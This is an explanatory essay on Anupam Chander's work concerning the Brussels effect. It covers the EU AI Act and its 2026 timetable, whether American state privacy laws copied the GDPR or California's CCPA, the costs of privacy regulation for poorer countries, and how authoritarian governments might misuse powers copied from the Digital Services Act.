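# Anupam Chander on the EU AI Act, the Brussels effect and the limits of exporting regulation

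## The Brussels effect, the AI Act and Chander's work

The Brussels effect is the European Union's power to set rules that companies and governments outside its borders follow, although no treaty obliges them to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it in 2012. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for artificial intelligence (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*). The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and many people expected it to spread abroad as the GDPR had. That expectation relies on the usual account of the GDPR's influence, part of which Anupam Chander disputes.

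Chander is the Scott K. Ginsburg Professor of Law and Technology at Georgetown University in Washington. He taught for 18 years at the University of California, Davis, and before that practised international finance law in New York and Hong Kong. He studies the regulation of technology that crosses borders, largely through trade law. His book *The Electronic Silk Road* (2013) is about online trade in services, and "Data Nationalism" (2015, with Uyên P. Lê) is about laws that keep data inside a country. In *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2021), he and two co-authors argued that California, more than Brussels, drove privacy law in the American states. In "When the Digital Services Act Goes Global" (2024), he asks what an authoritarian leader would do with powers like those in the EU's law on online platforms. Georgetown Law also lists "The National Security Internet" (2026) and a forthcoming book,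 *Source Code*, on how law made the internet. The outside grants in his CV include three Google Research Awards, for work on free speech and technology (2012–13), data flows across borders (2013–14) and the Internet of Things and international trade (2015). The Mellon and Knight foundations have also funded him.

### How the effect works

Bradford's theory describes when a strict European rule will lead a company that sells both in the EU and elsewhere to change what it does outside the EU. Her five conditions are market size, regulatory capacity, strict standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility.

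A company can escape a rule by leaving the market, so the market has to be too valuable to abandon. Regulatory capacity means the skill to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Siegmann and Anderljung add that buyers in other countries may treat compliance with a competent regulator's rules as a sign that the product is trustworthy. The standards must also be stricter than those elsewhere on at least some points, or a company would change nothing by following them everywhere.

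The least obvious of Bradford's five conditions is inelastic targets, meaning targets that cannot move out of the regulator's reach. Consumers stay where they live, but capital can move to a country with lighter rules. Siegmann and Anderljung recast the condition in terms of demand. If compliance makes an AI product more expensive or worse, and European customers stop buying it, the EU market shrinks and the company has less reason to stay.

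All of this explains why a company obeys a strict rule inside the EU. The rule spreads abroad only if there is non-divisibility, meaning that the company finds it too costly or impractical to offer one version of its product in the EU and another elsewhere. The obstacle can be legal, technical or economic. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung point to what they call early forking. If a rule affects something fundamental, such as the data used to train the system, the European and non-European versions diverge near the start of development, and the company has to maintain two sets of technology. A label that tells users they are talking to a machine is much easier to turn off by country. Even there, they saw a modest chance that companies would keep the label everywhere, because removing it might look dishonest.

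The Brussels effect is de facto when a company applies EU rules to its operations outside the EU because one standard suits it better than several, and de jure when a government outside the EU models a law on EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways a de jure effect can arise. Foreign lawmakers may borrow the European text because they think it is good. The EU may promote its model in international bodies or press for it through trade terms. A de facto effect may also make a de jure one more likely, since a new law costs companies little if they already comply with something like it.

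Both effects differ from the EU's direct legal reach. An American company that sells an AI system in Germany has to obey the AI Act there. A de facto effect begins only when the company also offers the same version to customers in Brazil, where the Act does not apply. Foreign companies' compliance with the Act is therefore not evidence of a Brussels effect unless we also know what they do for customers outside the EU.

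### One company, two decisions

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells software that ranks job applicants. It earns €40 million a year in the EU and €100 million elsewhere. It has decided to stay in the EU and has already paid for a version that complies with EU rules, but it still has to decide what to sell to customers outside the EU. Maintaining a second, non-compliant version would cost €6 million a year in separate code, testing and customer support.

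Suppose first that the EU rule mostly requires logs and documentation. Some customers outside the EU find the compliant version slower to set up, and the company expects to lose 3% of its revenue there, or €3 million. That is less than the €6 million it would spend on a second version, so it sells the EU version everywhere, and job applicants in countries with no AI law benefit from the European rule.

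Now suppose the rule forces the company to remove a feature that employers outside the EU like, such as software that reads emotions from applicants' faces on video. The company expects to lose 12% of its revenue outside the EU, or €12 million, if it removes the feature for all customers. A second version costs only €6 million, so the company makes one, and the rule changes only the version sold in the EU.

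In general the company extends the EU rule when

*C* > *s* × *R*

where *C* is the yearly cost of keeping a second version, *R* is revenue outside the EU and *s* is the share of that revenue it would lose by selling the EU version there. (This treats lost revenue as lost profit, which is roughly right for software.) With the numbers above, the tipping point is a loss of 6%. If the company earned €300 million outside the EU, the tipping point would fall to 2%, and even the mild rule would be worth avoiding. Size therefore cuts both ways. A company has to be fairly large to sell in both markets at all, but a very large one can more easily afford two versions.

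Siegmann and Anderljung made this comparison product by product for the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets are more regional.

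### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. The rules are stricter for AI systems that pose greater risks.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine banned practices. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It can apply to a general image generator as well as a purpose-built "nudification" app, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

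The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes heavy duties on those who provide and use them. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. Providers, the companies that develop or sell the system, must manage its risks, keep records and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. Before it goes on sale, they must also put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have duties too. According to the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities and anyone using a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness or price insurance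 must first assess its effect on fundamental rights. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate that the high-risk tier would cover 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

Below that tier, the Act imposes only transparency duties. Providers must make clear that a chatbot is a machine and mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. The Act sets no specific duties for the many remaining AI systems.

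The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Commission can add models to this group based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. Most providers of models in this group have signed a voluntary code of practice, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

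*Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to foreign companies in two main ways. It covers any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. A firm in Singapore that scores applicants for an employer in Paris would come under the Act even if it never sold its software in Europe.

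The fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover, which makes them heavy for large foreign companies with modest European sales. The compliance firm Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the maximum as the higher of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for false or misleading information. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can separately fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

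National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the Commission in Brussels, supervises general-purpose models. The Office's role expanded in July 2026, and it now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. This makes it the most important regulator for a large American developer with its own chatbot.

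### What applies in December 2026

The European Union made these changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Its chief effect was to postpone the main high-risk duties, which had been due to start days later. The current timetable is as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
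|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for content generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
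| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for products. Technical standards were the main obstacle. They turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and a company that meets them is presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

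The Omnibus also lightened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must only support that knowledge. AI in machinery moves largely to the separate law on machines. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt from most of them until their makers significantly change the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. But the same regulation also added a ban and strengthened the AI Office, so the package is not only deregulation.

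The postponement matters for the Brussels effect because Siegmann and Anderljung expected the high-risk duties to produce the clearest de facto effect, and no company has to meet those duties yet. For now, any evidence of companies extending binding AI Act rules abroad has to come from the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models.

### Chander's record on AI rules

Chander has written far less about AI rules than about privacy and platforms. His CV, which records talks up to the end of 2024, lists no full-length article on the AI Act. The closest academic works are a chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Trade", and an article with Noelle Wurst, "Applying International Economic Law to Artificial Intelligence". Both date from 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. An earlier article, "The Racist Algorithm?" (2017), is about discrimination by automated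 systems.

Chander's views on AI regulation appear mostly in talks and slides. He spoke on "Various Approaches to Governing AI" to Brazil's Superior Court of Justice in April 2023, and on lessons for AI from privacy law at the University of Hong Kong in January 2024. In November 2024 he gave a keynote, "The Global Race to Regulate AI", at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. These are weaker evidence than articles, because a talk's title gives only the topic and slides often leave out the reasoning. The newspaper and magazine pieces in his CV cover other subjects, such as TikTok and data localisation, and the CV has no list of his comments to the press. Sarah Chander, a European digital-rights advocate who has commented on the AI Act, is a different person.

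## Whose privacy law did American states copy?

In *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021) argued that the usual story of the Brussels effect is wrong to say that even the United States was now following Europe. California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the first American law to protect personal data across all industries, in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect. Journalists nicknamed it "GDPR lite", which fitted the usual story.

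They do not dispute Europe's influence elsewhere. By one count, 142 countries had a broad data privacy law in 2020, and most of the recent laws follow the GDPR. They claim that American states writing privacy bills after 2018 worked from California's law, the CCPA, and that the CCPA is not a copy of the GDPR. The argument needs both points, because if the CCPA were only a shortened GDPR, a state that copied it would be indirectly copying European law.

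### How a strict rule spreads

Scholars have named three mechanisms after places. In the Delaware effect, companies choose their regulator. American states apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to relations between its shareholders and directors, so a company that operates mainly in Kansas can choose Delaware's corporate law. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have incorporated in Delaware. Other states defer to Delaware's rules without adopting them.

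Chander and colleagues use the term "California effect" for governments copying a stricter government. The classic case is car emissions. Congress allowed only California to set tighter limits than the federal ones, but let other states adopt either standard. In 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced they would follow California. David Vogel, who named the effect, thought it more likely when the stricter jurisdiction has a large market and when a strong central institution can harmonise the rules. It also helps if campaigners can ally with companies that already bear the cost and want their competitors to bear it too.

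In this scheme, the Brussels effect covers only de facto spread. Both Brussels and California can cause either de facto spread or copying by governments. A 2003 California law required websites to post privacy policies, and websites posted them for the whole world, which was a de facto effect. When a country rewrites its privacy law to make data transfers from Europe easier, its government is copying Brussels. American privacy law therefore raises two questions: whose text did legislators copy, and whose rules did companies apply to Americans without having to?

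### The GDPR and the CCPA compared

The two laws are superficially similar. Both define personal data broadly enough to include an IP address. Both let people see the data a company holds about them, receive it in a portable format and, in some circumstances, have it deleted. Both cover data brokers, which trade in information about people they may never have dealt with. The table lists the main differences Chander and colleagues found, based on the CCPA before its later amendments.

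| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Data protection is a fundamental right; using personal data requires consent or one of five other legal grounds | Consumer protection; companies may collect and use data unless a rule forbids it |
| Who must comply | Companies, non-profits, governments and individuals that process personal data | Businesses with over $25 million in yearly revenue, data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or half their revenue from selling data |
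| Individual rights | Access, correction, erasure, portability, objection, withdrawal of consent, limits on automated decisions | Notice, access, portability, narrower deletion, opt-out from sale |
| Enforcement | Specialist regulators; fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue; individual complaints | State attorney general; up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional; private lawsuits only over data breaches |

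The most important difference between the GDPR and California's law is the need for a legal basis. Suppose the maker of a running app wants to record its users' routes and sell them to advertisers. Under the GDPR, it needs a legal basis before it collects anything. It must also state its purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires and delete the data once the purpose no longer justifies keeping it. In California, it may collect the routes by default, but it has to tell users what it collects and why, and it must stop selling an adult's data if that person objects.

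The CCPA is stricter than the GDPR on some points. Its right to stop a sale has fewer exceptions than the European right to object, and its portability right may extend to what a company has inferred about someone. The CCPA is also more specific, which makes copying from it easy to spot. The GDPR has a general requirement to provide clear information, while the CCPA prescribes a toll-free telephone number and a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information".

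Constitutional law adds to the differences between European and American privacy law. European courts enforce data protection as a right against private companies and often give it priority over free expression. In the United States, the First Amendment may prevent a state from making third parties erase information they obtained lawfully. The CCPA's deletion right therefore covers only businesses that collected the data directly from the consumer.

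Whether the CCPA is a different kind of law from the GDPR depends partly on which features one considers most important. Its list of individual rights resembles European law more than its legal basis does. The case against calling it "GDPR lite" is strong on the legal basis, where the two laws have opposite defaults.

### What the bills copied

Chander and colleagues counted at least 17 states besides California that considered or enacted comprehensive privacy laws in 2018 and 2019. Including states that only set up task forces, the total was at least 19, plus Puerto Rico.

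Connecticut's bill of January 2019 used California's definitions of "business" and "personal information" and required the same telephone number and link. A Massachusetts bill from the same month borrowed much of California's wording, then went further by letting consumers sue for $750 per incident. At least seven other states had bills that the three scholars regarded as largely clones of the CCPA. None had proposed a full European-style law.

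The North Dakota bill shows that shared wording is better evidence of where drafters found their text than of why anyone wanted a law. Its sponsor decided to act after watching a television programme about the GDPR, so Europe was at least part of the reason for the bill, but the drafters took their main definitions from California. They also added a more European requirement of written consent before disclosure.

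Most of these were also only proposals. Connecticut and North Dakota replaced theirs with studies. Nevada passed a law in 2019 that, like California's, let consumers stop the sale of their data, but it gave them no right to access or delete it.

Washington State was the main exception. Its bill used the GDPR's terms "controller" and "processor", required risk assessments and restricted automated decisions. Microsoft, one of the state's largest companies, had already extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide, and it lobbied for the bill. A similar law at home would cost it little and might cost its local competitors more, which gave it a commercial reason to join the kind of alliance Vogel described. The bill passed the state senate 46 to 1 but failed to become law in 2019 and again in 2020.

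The text of federal bills shows much less evidence of California's influence. Chander and colleagues count at least ten federal privacy bills in 2018 and 2019, and examine three closely. Senator Ron Wyden's bill drew on both the CCPA and the GDPR. Senator Brian Schatz's imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, an idea from American legal scholars. Senator Marco Rubio's extended a 1974 law on government records to private companies. Chander and colleagues nevertheless credit California with prompting the federal bills, because businesses facing many different state laws wanted a single federal law to override them. That is plausible, but the CCPA passed only a month after the GDPR took effect, so the timing of the bills cannot separate the influence of the two laws.

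### Norm entrepreneurs and the American exemption

The causal account in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* centers on "norm entrepreneurs", individuals who push for a new rule and build support for it. In California the most important was Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer. With Rick Arney, who had worked in the state legislature, and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA employee, he prepared a privacy law for voters to approve directly. They gathered about 629,000 signatures. A law passed by voters would have been very hard to amend, so legislators hurried to pass a version that would persuade Mactaggart to withdraw his proposal before the deadline of 28 June 2018.

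Chander and colleagues give several reasons why other states then used California's law as a model. The CCPA was about 25 pages long and already written for an American legal setting, whereas the GDPR has 99 articles and 173 introductory recitals. Legislators could also expect less opposition from companies that had to obey California's law anyway.

California had a record of leading on privacy, too. In 2003 it required companies to tell people when a security breach exposed their data. The data broker ChoicePoint then suffered a breach affecting nearly 145,000 people, and at first told only the 35,000 in California. After an outcry it notified the rest. Dozens of states soon copied the law, and all fifty now have a breach notification law. The EU also borrowed the idea for the GDPR.

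The three scholars call the GDPR's influence real but secondary. In their account, it gave Americans a reason to ask why Europeans had better protection, and it made new American laws cheaper to follow for companies that had already built systems to comply with the GDPR.

This leaves the question of why earlier European law had influenced American legislatures so little. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 restricted transfers of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection, and many governments changed their laws to qualify. The United States instead negotiated an exemption, the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, which let American companies receive European data if they certified each year that they followed a short set of principles. The EU's highest court struck the agreement down in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and the two sides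 negotiated a replacement. The court struck that down in 2020, and a third arrangement followed in 2023.

So American companies could keep importing data while Congress left the law largely as it was. This explanation doesn't really count against European market power, because American companies wanted European data badly enough that their government spent years negotiating for access. The EU had leverage, but the United States also had enough to secure special terms.

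Congress could also limit California's influence by overriding state privacy laws, and courts could do so by striking them down under the First Amendment or for excessively burdening trade between states. Chander and colleagues thought the CCPA would probably survive a challenge over interstate trade. They favoured a federal minimum that states could exceed, which would let them keep experimenting.

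### Did the GDPR cause the CCPA?

Gunst and De Ville (2021), in *The Brussels Effect: How the GDPR Conquered Silicon Valley*, tested the link between the GDPR and the CCPA with process-tracing, which looks for evidence of each step between a cause and its supposed effect. They examined the privacy policies of Apple, Facebook and Google, and then looked at lobbying to align the CCPA's implementation with the GDPR. They also checked whether California's government had used arguments linked to the Brussels effect when it drafted the law and its regulations. They concluded that the Brussels effect played a role in the CCPA's adoption, but that its strength varied across GDPR provisions.

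This weakens any claim that California acted independently of Europe. It is less of a problem for Chander and his co-authors, who accept that the GDPR reduced corporate resistance and drew attention to privacy. A finding that varies by provision also fits a law with European-looking access rights and an American legal basis. The remaining disagreement is about how much Europe mattered, and process-tracing is better at showing that a cause contributed than at measuring how much it did.

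Apple, Facebook and Google are also unusual companies. Google and Facebook announced in 2018 that their GDPR changes would apply worldwide, and commentators often cite them as proof of a de facto effect. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, studied a much larger group to find out whether American online services gave American users the protections they had to give Europeans. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017, before the GDPR took effect, to October 2019, more than a year afterwards. He tracked changes with text analysis and machine learning, and coded a sample by hand to judge their legal meaning.

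Many services rewrote their privacy policies because of the GDPR, but only a small minority adopted compliant policies for everyone. Most of those that brought their policies into line with the GDPR limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans. Privacy policies are an imperfect measure, because a company's promises may differ from what it does with data. But a company that promises certain rights only to Europeans has found a way to treat the two groups differently. In the terms of the hiring-software example, the cost of keeping a second version was low, so the condition of non-divisibility was not met.

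Frankenreiter also distinguishes companies that extend a rule because keeping two versions costs too much from those that hope to attract customers and look responsible. Only the first case amounts to Europe imposing its rule on transactions between American companies and American consumers, who might both have preferred the local one. His evidence suggests that the companies that applied the European rule globally mostly did so for other reasons. The study cannot show whether companies extended California's rules to the rest of the country, because its data end before the CCPA took effect in January 2020.

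### Negotiation, persuasion and trade

Europe's influence on other governments does not depend on companies' voluntary choices. In *Global Data Privacy*, Schwartz (2019) studied how Japan and the United States each negotiated with the EU over the terms for receiving European data. Japan sought a formal finding that its national law was adequate, while the United States obtained a scheme that individual companies could join. He concluded that the EU had bargained flexibly with each country, although its power to block data transfers gave it considerable leverage.

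Schwartz adds two reasons why governments might choose the European model even without that pressure. The model covers business and government in a single general law, which other countries can adopt fairly easily, and many people outside Europe have come to think its standards are right. He counts the CCPA as an example of that appeal. Chander's group disagrees with him on this point, seeing the CCPA as an American consumer law promoted by Californians.

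In his later article "The Trade Origins of Privacy Law" (2024), Chander argues that the desire to trade drove the spread of privacy law, first within Europe, where member states needed common rules, and then among countries that wanted to do business with the EU. This is compatible with *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, because trade can explain why so many other governments followed the EU, and the special transatlantic arrangements help explain why Congress did not.

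Frankenreiter's result also fits. A company may build tools for handling European requests but not offer them to Americans until a law requires it, so the GDPR can make American legislation easier to pass even when it has little de facto effect.

### The state laws that passed

By the end of 2024, 19 states had general consumer privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's, which applies mainly to very large companies. California was the first, but most of the others follow a law that Virginia passed in 2021, after *Catalyzing Privacy Law* was written. Virginia's drafters drew heavily on the failed Washington bill. Their law uses the terms "controller" and "processor" and requires assessments of risky data uses and consent for sensitive data. For most other data, it keeps the American default that companies need no legal ground to begin collecting, but lets consumers opt out of sale and targeted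 advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Connecticut, Texas and Rhode Island all had bills in 2019 that copied much of the CCPA, but the general privacy laws they passed between 2022 and 2024 were versions of the Virginia model. California's own law has moved closer to Europe's. In November 2020 the state's voters approved amendments, again promoted by Mactaggart, that created a dedicated privacy regulator and added a right to correct inaccurate data.

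Chander and colleagues expected the CCPA to become the national minimum standard. They may still be right that California started the wave of legislation, but the CCPA's text did not become the usual template. The bill they had treated as the exception, which used European vocabulary and had Microsoft's backing, became the more influential model.

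## What happens when a country adopts European rules

A country that copies the GDPR usually has to create and pay for a regulator, whereas Virginia left enforcement of its privacy law to its existing attorney general's office. Companies in that country also need staff who understand the law. In *Achieving Privacy*, a paper the World Bank commissioned, Chander, Abraham and colleagues (2021) asked whether poorer countries can afford these expenses. In 2023, Chander warned that a government might enforce a European platform law too readily and use it against its critics.

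### What a privacy law costs

The six authors found surprisingly little research on costs. They relied mainly on industry surveys of company spending and the published budgets of European and American regulators. For China, they found no studies of company costs and only scattered local budgets. They also interviewed a dozen experts and ran their own survey. It drew 51 replies from 17 countries, but they thought the respondents were too unrepresentative to base conclusions on.

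The estimates for companies vary widely. The International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY surveyed 370 organisations and found average privacy spending of $622,000 in 2019. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,263 organisations that year and found an average budget of $13.6 million for the GDPR alone. The two surveys counted different costs and reached different companies, so neither average is a good guide to what a typical business spends. Banks in Britain's FTSE 100 index spent an estimated $84 million each on the GDPR in 2018, or $93.8 million according to a table in the same paper.

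Small companies pay less in total but more for their size. In the first survey, organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees spent an average of $257,700, and those with at least 75,000 spent an average of $1.88 million. That is more than $50 per employee at the smaller organisations and no more than about $25 at the larger ones. In *Unlocking growth*, Decarolis and Firullo also describe the GDPR's costs as substantial, recurrent and uneven. The spending does not guarantee compliance either. More than half of the EU privacy professionals in the first survey said their organisations were neither "fully" nor "very" compliant.

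Regulators cost much less than corporate compliance. EU countries together spent €301 million on data protection authorities in 2021, less than a euro per person. Germany spent €94.7 million and Malta €0.6 million. Chander and colleagues concluded that governments can afford to enforce privacy law, even where companies struggle to follow it.

Their own evidence weakens that conclusion. Of 30 European authorities, 21 were dissatisfied with their resources. Only six had more than ten technology specialists, and each of the 11 lawyers at Austria's authority was handling over a hundred cases. Britain's investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, cost £2.4 million, more than four times Malta's annual budget. The figures show that a poor country could pay for a regulator like Malta's, but not that such a regulator could enforce the rules against a large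 technology company.

Regulators with few resources can still impose large fines. Luxembourg's authority, with a budget of under €7 million, fined Amazon $887 million, which Amazon challenged. The US Federal Trade Commission had only about 60 privacy staff, yet it imposed $5.8 billion in fines between May 2018 and early 2021, compared with $326 million from all the European authorities. One case against Facebook accounted for $5 billion of the American total.

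*Achieving Privacy* in effect advises poorer countries to adapt European law instead of copying it whole. It recommends that they write clear rules, exempt small businesses from some duties and share enforcement with their neighbours. An expert in Brazil told the researchers that even a local baker might have to appoint a data protection officer. Nigeria required audits from any organisation that handled data on more than 2,000 people a year, while California's threshold was 50,000. The researchers also suggested that a country could treat compliance with the GDPR or the CCPA as compliance with its own law.

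Poorer countries that copy European law have rarely received the adequacy finding that lets European data flow in freely. In the quarter-century after the 1995 directive, only two developing countries, Argentina and Uruguay, received one. Japan received one after 80 rounds of negotiation. Chander and colleagues thought standard contracts between companies were a more realistic route for most poor countries.

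The Center for Global Development, a think tank, is less optimistic about enforcement. It reports early evidence that many countries with data protection laws enforce them weakly and have regulators that lack independence. A larger budget would help with enforcement but could make the lack of independence worse, because a government that controls its regulator could use it more effectively. In China, for example, the authorities reportedly shut down about 33,600 apps in 2018 and 2019 in a campaign against pornography, gambling, malicious software and other disfavoured content. Chander's team judged that much of China's enforcement in the digital economy was about public order.

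### The Putin test

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets out how online platforms must handle illegal content and users' complaints. It also requires the largest platforms to reduce wider risks, such as threats to elections. In *When the Digital Services Act Goes Global*, Chander (2023) calls the DSA a "meta law" because it regulates the private rules that platforms apply to what people post. He then applies the Putin test, in which he asks what an authoritarian leader would do with the powers a law grants.

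Chander considers the DSA's powers well-intentioned and does not accuse the EU of authoritarianism. He argues that another country can copy the text without what he calls "the old soil of institutions, practices, and people". He thinks this is most dangerous with laws about speech, because every leader has a reason to suppress criticism.

Each EU country has a regulator for the DSA, called the Digital Services Coordinator. It can demand information from a platform, inspect its offices, seize data and ask a court to suspend the service temporarily. In the EU the Coordinator must be independent, and companies can see the case file, defend themselves and go to court. But the DSA leaves many of these safeguards to national law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A government that copied only the DSA could give the same powers to a political ally whom judges would not dare to overrule.

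The Coordinator also chooses "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. Flaggers need relevant expertise and must be accurate, objective and independent of the platforms. The Coordinator can suspend a flagger while investigating it for abuse, but as Chander points out, this safeguard works only if the Coordinator and the flagger are not politically aligned. A ruling party's supporters could obtain the status and report an opposition video as defamation. The DSA does not oblige the platform to delete everything a flagger reports, but a platform facing a hostile regulator may find it safer to do so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns about abuse of this system in *Principles for a Human Rights-Centred Application of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

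Coordinators also certify the out-of-court bodies that hear users' disputes with platforms. According to Rebecca Tushnet's notes on the *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium*, where Chander presented his argument in April 2023, he described certification as deciding who the judges are. In the EU, these bodies cannot issue binding decisions. Another country could easily drop that limit, and a panel of government supporters could then order platforms to restore official propaganda.

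The emergency powers belong to the European Commission. During a serious threat to public security or health, it can require the largest platforms to assess how their services contribute to the crisis and to take action, initially for up to three months. The companies choose the measures, and the Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of regulators from the 27 member countries. The Commission can also start work on voluntary crisis protocols, which must include safeguards for free expression. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, objected to the crisis mechanism while the EU was negotiating the law behind closed doors. A government outside the EU that copied the mechanism would have no board of other countries' regulators to persuade, and it could define the crisis itself.

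Outside emergencies, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission and the Coordinators can issue guidelines recommending how, but must first consult the public and consider the effect on fundamental rights. Chander worries that an authoritarian government could turn such recommendations into pressure to suppress speech. He points to Nigeria, which banned Twitter for about half a year in 2021 after the company deleted tweets by the president that it thought might promote violence. To have the ban lifted, the company reportedly promised to set up a Nigerian office, pay tax there and take account of the government's security concerns. With a DSA of its own, Nigeria could have presented such terms as risk mitigation. A West African regional court ruled the ban unlawful, but only months after it had ended.

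Chander also examines the requirement that foreign companies appoint a legal representative in the EU. The representative can be a company, so the main threat is a fine. A government that required local employees instead could threaten to jail them. Apple and Google removed an app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny only after Russian authorities threatened to arrest the companies' local staff.

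Large fines make all these powers more attractive to a government that wants leverage. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR.

### Abuse inside Europe

A few months after the symposium, riots broke out in France over a police shooting, and President Emmanuel Macron raised the possibility of blocking social media. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, said the law would soon allow a ban on platforms that did not immediately delete calls for revolt. Florence G'sell, a legal scholar, pointed out that the power was much narrower. A regulator would have to ask a judicial authority for a temporary restriction, and the platform would have to be committing a serious and persistent breach involving a crime that threatened lives or safety. These limits would prevent the kind of ban Breton described only because a court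 would have to apply them.

At the symposium an audience member asked what would stop Hungary's government from abusing its DSA powers. Chander answered that the law often defers to national definitions of illegal content and that the system for enforcing the Charter had an enormous backlog. Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, agreed that the risk was real but said that national governments could not change the DSA's text and that the EU could now respond to an extreme government better than before.

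In *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), the Republican-majority House Judiciary Committee accuses the Commission itself of using the DSA to impose censorship worldwide, including on political speech and satire. The committee subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments. Its report presents one side of a political dispute and does not establish that the Commission fails the Putin test. But Chander had already warned in his article that European leaders and American presidents might also misuse such powers.

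### Should other countries wait?

Daphne Keller, who directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, wrote about exporting the DSA before Chander's article appeared. In *The EU's new Digital Services Act and the Rest of the World* (2022), she called the DSA far better than most platform laws proposed elsewhere. It regulates how platforms enforce their rules without banning new categories of lawful speech, and it avoids fixed deadlines such as removal within 24 hours. But she advised other governments to wait a few years and learn from its failures before writing similar laws.

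Chander is partly concerned about competition. Facebook first let users appeal the removal of photos, videos and posts in 2018, when it was worth $374 billion. Under the DSA, much smaller companies must offer appeals once they outgrow an exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees and up to €10 million in turnover. A country that copied the law to restrain large American companies might therefore protect them from local rivals.

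Keller also shares much of Chander's concern about state power. In her contribution to *The Brussels Effect*, a series of short videos, she names trusted flaggers and risk mitigation as powers open to abuse, and says the DSA is not yet mature enough to export responsibly. Waiting, as she advises, would help with poorly designed rules but would do little about a government that wants the powers because it can abuse them.

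One objection is that such a government does not need a European model. In 2021, before the EU adopted the DSA, Russia passed its law requiring foreign internet companies to open local offices. In *Innovators and Emulators*, the research group AidData identifies China as the leading innovator in digital censorship and says that China and Russia keep their laws deliberately vague. More recently, Nigeria's security service wrote to X and Meta demanding that they remove posts critical of the president, according to a September 2025 statement published by Access Now, a digital rights group.

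This is a good reason to doubt that the DSA would make much difference in Russia. The Putin test is more useful for countries where courts, journalists and opposition parties can still obstruct a censorship law. A government there can answer its critics by pointing out that the EU has the same rule.

### Has anyone copied the DSA?

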